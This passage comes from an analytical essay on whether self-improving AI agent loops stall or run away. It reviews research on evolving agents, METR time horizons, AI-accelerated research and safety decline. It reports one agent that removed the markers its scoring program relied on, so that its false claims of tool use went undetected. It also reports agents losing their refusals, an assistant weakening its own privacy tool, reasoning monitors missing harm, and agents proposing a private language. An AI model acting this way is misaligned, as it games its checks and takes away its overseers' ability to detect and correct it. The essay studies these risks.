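| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the agents hardly improved. Each new agent replaced its parent as long as it could still edit code, so a poor change affected every later agent. The archive keeps the parent available, so a failed child wastes only computing time.

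That protection matters because self-modification often fails. In the full system, 51.3% of the children kept the basic ability to edit code. If each change had that chance of success and nobody removed the failures, only about one line of descent in 800 would still work after ten changes.

The archive also preserved agents that looked unpromising. Scores in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent twice fell below the parent's before improving again. A developer who kept only the current leader could have discarded that lineage.

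The evidence that self-modification itself helps is weaker. Agents also improved when the starting agent made all the changes, though their gains slowed sooner. The difference between 50.0% and 39.0% is meaningful if it holds up, but even with 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got consistent scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

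They also argue that the improvements carry over to other models. This held on SWE-bench, where, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so some of what evolved was specific to one model.

The run took about two weeks, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with looser limits, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit their own procedure for making modifications. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole family of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre score could then be a good parent if its descendants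 keep improving. This comes close to selecting directly for the ability to avoid stagnation.

### Self-copying programs from random ones

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on people to build the archive and choose the tests. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether copying can begin without a score. They filled a simulated pool with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. In each round, the simulation joined programs in random pairs, ran the result and separated the two halves. A running program could overwrite both itself and its partner.

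In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs came to dominate the pool within 16,000 rounds. This also happened in roughly 50% of runs with no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings, so random mutation was not necessary. It happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, so luck in the starting material was not the main cause either.

When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one handwritten self-copying program in a pool of random programs, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. The code of a program it was paired with could destroy it before it had spread. A loop with a gain above 1 can end early through the same kind of bad luck.

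The results depended heavily on the language. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run changed within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copier appeared even after billions of program runs. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of SUBLEQ. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular copier is about 1 in 10^60. Other sequences might also work, but evidently too few to make a difference. A copier added to the SUBLEQ pool often took over there too.

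In SUBLEQ, selection has nothing to act on until the first copier exists, so a high enough barrier to one forming by chance can prevent growth for a very long time. But people can remove this brake by adding a copier themselves. Developers do the equivalent whenever they give AI agents permission to start other agents.

These programs became good at occupying memory, but nothing in the experiment required them to solve a problem for anyone, so they are not evidence about skill. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation, Coreworld, in which simple two-instruction copiers often took over, while a more complex one that the researchers supplied died out through its own copying errors.

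### Personas that spread through users

The most discussed possible case of selection outside a laboratory concerns chatbot personas. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. She describes users who came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot, then posted its manifestos and shared texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. She named the personas "Spiral Personas" because spirals were a common theme.

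Lopez found almost no cases matching the full pattern before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to begin with OpenAI's GPT-4o, though users often moved a persona to another company's model later. She tried a few of the shared texts, and about half produced a persona of roughly the right kind, even with the newer GPT-5.

This looks like selection because some texts spread and carry recognisable features with them. Users can copy a text exactly by pasting it, so Eigen's threshold hardly limits the text. The persona is more exposed to copying errors because a model has to generate it again each time. The timing also suggests that the personas may have arisen independently. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March and gave ChatGPT memory of past chats on 10 April. If an update made one model inclined to talk about spirals, thousands of similar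 personas could appear without any descending from another. Lopez herself considers the March update the likely main cause of the boom.

Telling inheritance from a shared cause would require tracing which text led to which persona and checking whether small differences between texts predict how often people copy them. Lopez's evidence does not allow this. She looked for accounts that posted about their personas, so users who kept theirs private or soon lost interest would rarely appear, and she could not estimate the gain. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, raises the related question of what the comparison with parasites predicts.

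Lopez considers most cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs, but she also found benign ones and thinks psychosis is the exception. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would make the spreading misguided altruism. The objection bears on whether the relationship is parasitic, but selection can still operate, because a text that makes people want to help will be copied more than one that leaves them indifferent.

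### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks draws a much broader conclusion from the same conditions. He argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. The most influential AI agents would then probably be selfish, even if some developers built altruistic ones.

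His main example compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The first has fewer options. If the second earns more, its owner expands and rivals deploy similar agents. As companies hand over more decisions to such agents, people also lose some of their power to choose the next generation of agents.

The argument also applies to degenerating loops, since a loop that stalls earns nothing and attracts no imitators. But Hendrycks considers the inheritance condition met as long as each generation resembles the one before in any way. That is enough for selection to have some effect, but under Eigen's threshold a complicated trait needs much closer copying to survive many generations. For example, a habit of exploiting legal loopholes might persist if companies copy the whole agent but disappear if they imitate only its general design.

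Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly, as behavior that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He includes many cases in which an AI system takes over a person's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, adds systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. If "selfish" includes a useful product that displaces workers, the claim that influential agents will be selfish is easier to accept, but it gives less reason to expect them to deceive people or seize power.

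Critics can also point to domestication. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced many dogs that are friendlier to people than wolves are. Developers can likewise choose agents for obedience and honesty. This is a good reply while buyers can recognise those traits and will pay for them. It is weaker where an agent that only appears honest sells equally well, or where agents spread without anyone choosing them.

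Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable. He writes that unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on, and he recommends regulation, limits on agents' actions and careful design of their goals.

The speed of selection is uncertain too. Hendrycks imagines future systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times per hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged about one new agent every four hours. Selection for a skill can't go faster than the skill can be tested, and serious tests of long tasks take time. Text that spreads by repetition needs no such test, so it could evolve much faster.

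### What selection rewards

Selection and degeneration can also work together, when a loop survives because its content has become simple and repetitive. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman repeatedly moved viral RNA into fresh tubes containing the enzyme that copies it. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 218. The text that appeared 10,637 times on Moltbook was also a great success by the standard of copying.

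A deliberately chosen measure can have similar results. When Kong and colleagues rewarded variety, their models produced different strings of nonsense. Zhang and colleagues saw a failure that looked more purposeful when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their scoring program searched the agents' text for markers that accompanied real tool use. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, so the program could no longer detect the false claims, which continued. Another agent did reduce the problem but scored only 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favoured the agent that removed the markers.

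Such cases do not show that selection favours harm in general. A harmful trait spreads under selection for usefulness only if it helps a loop score well or get copied, or if it comes along with another trait that does. Most harmful behaviours, such as deleting the user's files, would make a loop less popular.

When harm does help a loop spread, the outcome depends on how well people check for it. Suppose that 1% of loops cheat on their tests and that cheating gives them 50% more copies per round. Without checks, cheating loops make up about 57% of all loops after 12 rounds. If people remove 40% of the cheating loops each round, those loops leave only 0.9 times as many copies as the others (1.5 × 0.6) and slowly disappear. Removing any share above a third each round is enough to make them decline.

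That calculation assumes all cheats are equally easy to catch. If one in ten cheats always passes the check, those cheats start as only 0.1% of all loops but keep their full advantage, and after 18 rounds they make up about 60%. An imperfect check can therefore seem to work for many rounds while the cheats it cannot detect spread.

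## Whether the brake weakens as models improve

Selection changes which loops people keep running, but a new generation of models changes all of them at once, because a developer can put the new model into an existing loop without redesigning it. Whether this weakens the brake depends on whether incompetence or degeneration is what stops the loops, since a better model makes fewer mistakes but may still degenerate.

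### How a small gain in reliability removes a brake

Suppose a loop has 1,000 steps and any error makes the whole loop fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the loop about 0.004% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 37% of the time. The two models would be hard to tell apart in a short test, because the weaker one makes no errors in about 37% of 100-step tests.

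Now suppose that every loop that finishes starts three more like it. The gain is then three times the chance of finishing.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 0.0001 |
| 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| 99.8% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1.10 |
| 99.95% | 61% | 1.82 |

Going from 99% to 99.8% removes four-fifths of the errors, and the loop still dies out quickly. Halving the remaining errors, to reach 99.9%, raises the gain above 1, so the loop no longer dies out. Tests of the 99.8% model would correctly show its loops dying out, but that result would not hold for a slightly better model.

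A model has a 50% chance of finishing a loop whose length in steps is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, cuts errors tenfold and so allows loops ten times as long.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

In practice, few errors are fatal. The loops that translated Bun repaired thousands of them. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors has about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, the same as an agent that errs a tenth as often and repairs nothing. If it repairs 99% of its errors, the chance is about 90%. Better tests can therefore remove the brake without any change in the model, by helping the agent find and repair more of its errors.

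Errors can also cause further errors, as when an agent misreads a file early on and builds everything else on the misreading. With 1,000 steps and a 1% error rate, there are about 10 original errors. If every error causes 0.9 others on average (a gain of 0.9), the total is 10 / (1 − 0.9), or about 100. But if the agent repairs half of all errors before they cause others, about 5 original errors remain, and each unrepaired error leads to only 0.45 further unrepaired errors on average. The total left unrepaired is then 5 / (1 − 0.45), or about 9.

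These calculations assume that somebody can undo a mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hot Mess of AI* that random deviations usually accumulate over a series of actions unless something actively corrects them, and that real-world actions are often irreversible. Unreliability is therefore a stronger brake on an agent that has to avoid alerting a defender than on one that edits files it can restore. Autoresearch made progress even though it discarded nearly all of its changes, and by early 2026 unreliability had largely stopped acting as a brake on loops of that kind.

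### How long a task models can finish

The best-known evidence on reliability over long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

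In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The new estimates generally lay within the confidence intervals of the old ones. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to 20%. Even if the later figure is reduced by the full 20%, the horizon grew more than fourfold in nine months.

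METR also reports horizons at 80% success. These are shorter than the 50% horizons, but METR says the trend is very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A loop whose errors are irreversible may need 99% reliability, so the published figures are least informative about the loops where unreliability is the strongest brake.

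If errors were independent, as in the 1,000-step calculation, a model run six times on each task near its 50% horizon would get the same result every time on only about 3% of them. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore come from a missing skill rather than bad luck. Rerunning the loop would not fix those, but a new model that has the skill could go from never succeeding to always succeeding. The brake on a particular dangerous task may disappear in one release, even while the average horizon rises smoothly.

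In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test with few long tasks cannot measure long horizons precisely. If a test had ten tasks of more than 16 hours and a model solved five, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. METR could therefore no longer tell how fast the horizon was growing, so its warning is not evidence of a slowdown or a speed-up.

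Doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it does not explain the growth during 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the 2 to 30 minute range.

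### Work that no program can score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Most jobs are closer to this messier, human-judged work, and so is deciding what to study in research.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered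 none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement over a longer period. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for graphics processors and full web access. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

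The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions similar to the human authors', then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of the model budget unspent. They also drifted, ignoring explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

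The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Verification does little good if the agents cannot act on the criticism.

The study does not show whether a company could get around this by generating thousands of papers and keeping those that the AI reviewers accept. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well as one with good judgement.

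Two papers are also a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time, both attempts would still fail 49% of the time. The original authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the same weaknesses appeared in both projects, and nearly all of them recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, though the result describes models from mid-2026.

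Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid progress. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them.

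Naam is probably right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment, and METR says much the same. The slow growth is harder to interpret. Staff may give better models harder tasks of the same nominal length, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. His data also come from companies that chose what to release, and he uses little or nothing from Anthropic because it has not published comparable detail.

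Poor judgement would slow a loop that has to find good research ideas. It offers much less protection against a loop that grows by copying, because copying is a verifiable task: an agent can check whether a new copy runs or a stolen password works. Models are improving fastest at the skills needed for this kind of loop.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The most direct evidence about runaway through research comes from an investigation METR conducted inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible. Anthropic's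 own benchmark index showed an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI-assisted work, not fully autonomous work, so people still direct much of it.

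Infobae notes that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

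Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes the report as confirmation that recursive self-improvement may be close. He says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and is not confident in that conclusion.

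A doubled pace is not the same as a gain of 2, or even of 1. Suppose that people contribute one unit of progress in each generation of models, and that each unit of progress in one generation adds g units in the next. The pace then develops as follows, starting from 1:

| Gain (g) | Next generation | Second | Third | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
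| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | grows without limit |

After one generation, all three values lie within the interval that METR reports for Anthropic's index, so the loop may have nearly finished speeding up, or it may never stop speeding up by itself. The model is crude, because ideas may become harder to find and the gain may change as AI models improve. But it shows that the sign to look for is whether each increase in pace is smaller than the last, as happens when the gain is below 1, or larger, as happens when it is above 1.

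The available estimates do not yet form such a series. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR arrived at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the three figures can't be read as a steady rise. To find out whether the increases are growing, somebody would have to repeat the same measurement on the same kind of data.

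The feedback from AI to AI research has become strong enough to measure, so this part of the brake has probably weakened. No published evidence establishes that the feedback could sustain itself without people.

### Whether failures become more random

Even a model that makes fewer errors might make them in a way that prevents it from following a long plan. Hägele and colleagues separate two kinds of error. If a model answers the same question many times and keeps giving the same wrong answer, its error is mostly bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, its error is mostly variance. They write

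error = bias² + variance

and define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means that the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means that its failures follow no consistent pattern.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Among attempts at the same question, those of above-average length were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the question cannot be the whole explanation.

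Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest questions, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

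They predict from this that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, incoherence could act as a brake on runaway, because a loop that keeps changing direction will have trouble carrying out a long plan.

However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 20, while a larger one has 5 and 10. Incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but total error falls from 50 to 15 and variance falls by half. The larger model would keep to a plan better than the smaller one, even though a larger share of its failures would be random.

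Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. Averaging ten answers from the larger model in the example would cut its variance from 10 to 1. They note that averaging is impractical for irreversible actions. But a coding agent can restore its files, try again, and use a test to pick the best attempt. Incoherence is therefore a weak brake on loops that have good verifiers.

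The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The pattern has yet to be tested on later models, which have much longer horizons.

### Whether newer models degenerate less in conversation

All the evidence so far concerns incompetence. Kong and colleagues' study of closed conversations compares models, which is the closest thing to a test of whether degeneration also weakens as models improve.

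They report detailed results for four models, of which GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest. The first two columns of scores break down the agents' averages from the Reddit comparison by model. The last column shows how much meaning varies late in conversations without a set topic. Higher scores mean more variety or more movement.

| Source | Breadth, Reddit questions | Distance, Reddit questions | Late variety, no topic |
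|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.242 | 0.346 | 0.405 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.244 | 0.407 | 0.346 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.330 | 0.434 | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.344 |
| People on Reddit | 0.562 | 0.507 | not measured |

The newest model had the narrowest discussions of Reddit questions and moved least from its starting point. When given no topic, it scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4-mini, an older model from the same company. DeepSeek-V3 ranked first in one setting and last in the other, so the ranking depends heavily on the task.

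A better measure of degeneration is how much breadth fell between the early and late parts. It fell by 0.016 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.023 for GPT-4-mini, 0.015 for Phi-4 and 0.006 for DeepSeek-V3. With only six questions, these differences are too small to rank the models, but they don't suggest that the newest model avoided degeneration.

Kong and colleagues found no clear evidence that a more capable model is better at avoiding repetition when told to. They instructed the agents to choose new subjects, settings and formats. The distance from the opening rose by 0.050 for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.089 for GPT-4-mini, but neither change was statistically reliable.

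However, there is weak evidence that newer models may keep moving for longer. The first 50 rounds of the 1,000-round conversations were used to predict how far from its opening each would level off. GPT-5.6 Terra ended up further away than predicted in all three runs, by 0.10 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded its prediction by 0.05 on average. But neither result was statistically significant, and the older DeepSeek-V3 also exceeded its prediction, by 0.06.

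Kong and colleagues found no evidence that semantic collapse diminished as capability increased, though they add that future models could behave differently. Their comparison is a limited test of progress because the models come from different companies and differ in size as well as age. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is a smaller relative of OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger test would use successive models of similar size from one company, with dozens of conversations each. Claude's conversations still loop, although their content has shifted from bliss to "meta-loops."

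There is good evidence that the brake weakens in task loops as models improve, but nobody has demonstrated this for closed conversation. This fits the explanation that closed loops degenerate because they lack correction, which a better model doesn't supply. It offers little reassurance about agents with tools, because their main limit has been their own errors, which are becoming rarer.

### Measurements that would show the brake failing

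The most useful measurement would be a direct estimate of the gain. Researchers could run a capped number of agents in an isolated environment and count how many further successful jobs each successful job sets off. If follow-up jobs occur at random and the true gain is 0.9, researchers would need to observe about 360 jobs to get a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. With only 20 jobs, they could not distinguish a loop that dies out from one that grows. The test also has to use about as many agents as the real system, since the gain can depend on how many there are.

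A second measurement is the number of useful rounds before decay. Researchers would give successive models the same long job and score each round on a test the agents can't see, until the score stops rising. They would need jobs that the best model can't finish, or they would hit the same ceiling METR did at 16 hours. They would also have to distinguish a loop that has decayed from one that has finished its work, as the Bun translation did.

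Removing the external signal would test degeneration more directly. Two copies of a loop would start from the same program with the same budget, but only one would receive test results. Suppose an older model gains 20 points with the results and loses 5 without them, while a newer model gains 30 with them and 10 without. The newer model would be making some progress without the signal. The experiment would need to run for many rounds, in case early gains reversed. Open-ended research allows a similar comparison. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, and unpublished papers provide fresh questions each time.

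Each of these measurements needs a rule for when to act, based on the upper end of its interval. An estimated gain of 0.8 with an interval from 0.5 to 1.2 does not show that the brake is holding.

Outside estimates also lag, because outsiders usually test models only after release. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and its public list omits several recent models. Companies use unreleased models in their own research. If the gain doubles every four months and a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the gain inside the company will be about 1.7 times what outsiders can measure. An outside estimate of 0.6 would then correspond to a gain of about 1 inside the company.

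## Harm from loops that do degenerate

A loop with a gain below 1 cannot run away, but it can still do harm before it dies out. Over 50 rounds, for example, it could delete files, leak passwords or give dangerous advice. The argument that safety can rely on this decay because runaway is unlikely therefore also assumes that a loop does no serious damage while it decays.

### Losing skill and losing restraint

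That premise is plausible if a loop loses its skill quickly. But models are also trained to tend to refuse harmful requests, and they can lose this restraint at a different speed. If they lose restraint first, they can still act for a time while holding back less.

Suppose an agent receives one harmful request per round. At the start it could carry out any request, but refuses all the harmful ones. If it keeps a fraction c of its skill and a fraction r of its restraint each round, the chance that it does harm in round t is

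c^t × (1 − r^t)

| Skill lost per round | Restraint lost per round | Highest chance of harm | Harmful acts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 59%, in round 17 | 41.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 25%, in round 14 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 2% | 6%, in round 9 | 1.5 |

All these loops end up harmless, because an agent with no skill left cannot do anything. But before that point, the agent that loses restraint quickly commits about 27 times as many harmful acts as the one that loses skill quickly.

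### Safety can fall while skill rises

In several experiments, agents became less safe without becoming less capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent practise on SWE-bench for three rounds. The agent stored strategies from its past attempts in memory, while its weights stayed fixed. In a separate test, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the practice and 54.4% with the stored strategies in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

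Fewer than half of the requests that the agent no longer refused led to a successful attack. Some of the others may have failed because the agent lacked skill, in which case a more skilled agent with the same memory would do more harm.

Shao and colleagues also followed two small models through 200 steps of training on coding tasks that the models had set themselves. Safety declined gradually, so a model that passed a safety test early on could fail it later. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer as it would with an extra cue in its prompt, then becomes the teacher for the next round. The model became steadily more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the cue and the training answers were harmless.

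*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory rules or tools after feedback. The assistants ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and worked with a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Assistants that had rewritten themselves completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged copies. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. For example, one assistant changed a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

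The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the rewritten assistant failed. Across all the task versions they tried, the failure rates were 32.2% and 24.3%. Even that difference may be larger than in ordinary use, since they were searching for failures.

These assistants did not form a closed loop, because they received external feedback on whether they had completed a task. But Das and colleagues never showed them their safety scores. An external signal helps a loop keep the qualities that the signal measures, and a test of whether a program runs does not measure whether anyone should have written it. Adding external feedback to a loop can therefore remove degeneration as a brake without preserving the assistants' restraint.

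Skill and safety can also decline together. When assistants running on Kimi K2.5 rewrote their tools, their task completion rate was 12.5 percentage points lower, and they still had safety failures that the unchanged copies did not.

Monitoring can catch some of this harm. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only about 55% of the harmful outputs from assistants that had rewritten their tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

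### The theory in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most general claim about safety in loops. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, they argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

Their proof compares the agents' output with an ideal distribution, π*, which gives each possible output the probability it should have by human standards of safety. If P is the agents' current distribution, the loss of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from π*:

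D = Σ π*(z) × log(π*(z) / P(z))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs z. In each round, every agent trains on a finite sample of the group's output, which will often miss rare kinds of safe output, such as a careful answer to an unusual medical question. Wang and colleagues assume that a model gradually forgets an output if neither it nor anything similar appears in the training data. The lost probability must then go either to unsafe outputs or to a few common safe ones. They call the latter "safe-mode collapse", and D rises in both cases.

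This makes D a poor measure of danger. Suppose π* consists of 100 equally likely safe answers. A model that gives one of them 99% of the time, and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest, has a D of about 4.5 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives unsafe answers half the time, and otherwise chooses evenly among the 100 safe ones, has a D of only about 0.7. By this measure, the first model has lost far more safety, even though it never gives an unsafe answer.

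The word "always" in the paper's full title is also too strong, since the formal conclusion is that isolated self-evolution "typically" reduces safety. Like Zenil, Wang and colleagues rely on the data processing inequality, which rules out any gain in information about the safety standard but allows the information to stay constant. The decline depends on the assumption about forgetting, and on parts of the safe range becoming rare enough to go missing from samples.

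### Six kinds of failure on Moltbook

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theory with threads from Moltbook and sort the failures into three categories with two forms each.

| Category | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive degeneration | Consensus hallucination | Agents join the invented religion Crustafarianism and write doctrine for it |
| Cognitive degeneration | Sycophancy loop | Agents applaud a post calling for AI systems to break free of human control |
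| Alignment failure | Safety drift | Agents add details to a plan for destroying civilisation, partly as "hypothetical analysis" |
| Alignment failure | Collusion | An agent posts an access key as a joke and others play along |
| Communication collapse | Mode collapse | A bot posts the same compliment several times in a row |
| Communication collapse | Language encryption | Agents discuss and extend a symbolic language built from 256 basic concepts |

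The examples are weak evidence for the theory, which requires isolated agents that train on one another's output. Moltbook's agents had human owners, and *Agents in the Wild* found that their activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Posting on a forum also does not retrain a model.

Hostile threads were also unusual. *Agents in the Wild* classified 9.92% of posts as pro-human and 0.47% as anti-human. Replies to posts that contained attacks more often warned or reported (7.5%) than complied (4.9%), although 17.0% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question. The supposed collusion is doubtful too, because the agents who joked about the access key also told others not to use it and recommended replacing it.

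The two forms of communication collapse have opposite implications for safety. The bot repeated its compliment in reply to a post urging AI systems to go on strike and overthrow humanity. An agent stuck on one phrase cannot help with that, so degeneration acted as a brake here.

A private language, by contrast, could leave the agents as capable as before but prevent people from checking what they were doing. A monitor like the one Das and colleagues built would be useless if it could not understand the text. The Moltbook thread does not show that this happened. Some agents understood the proposed symbols and suggested using them to control internet-connected devices, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents could coordinate real work in the language.

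### Twenty rounds with a small model

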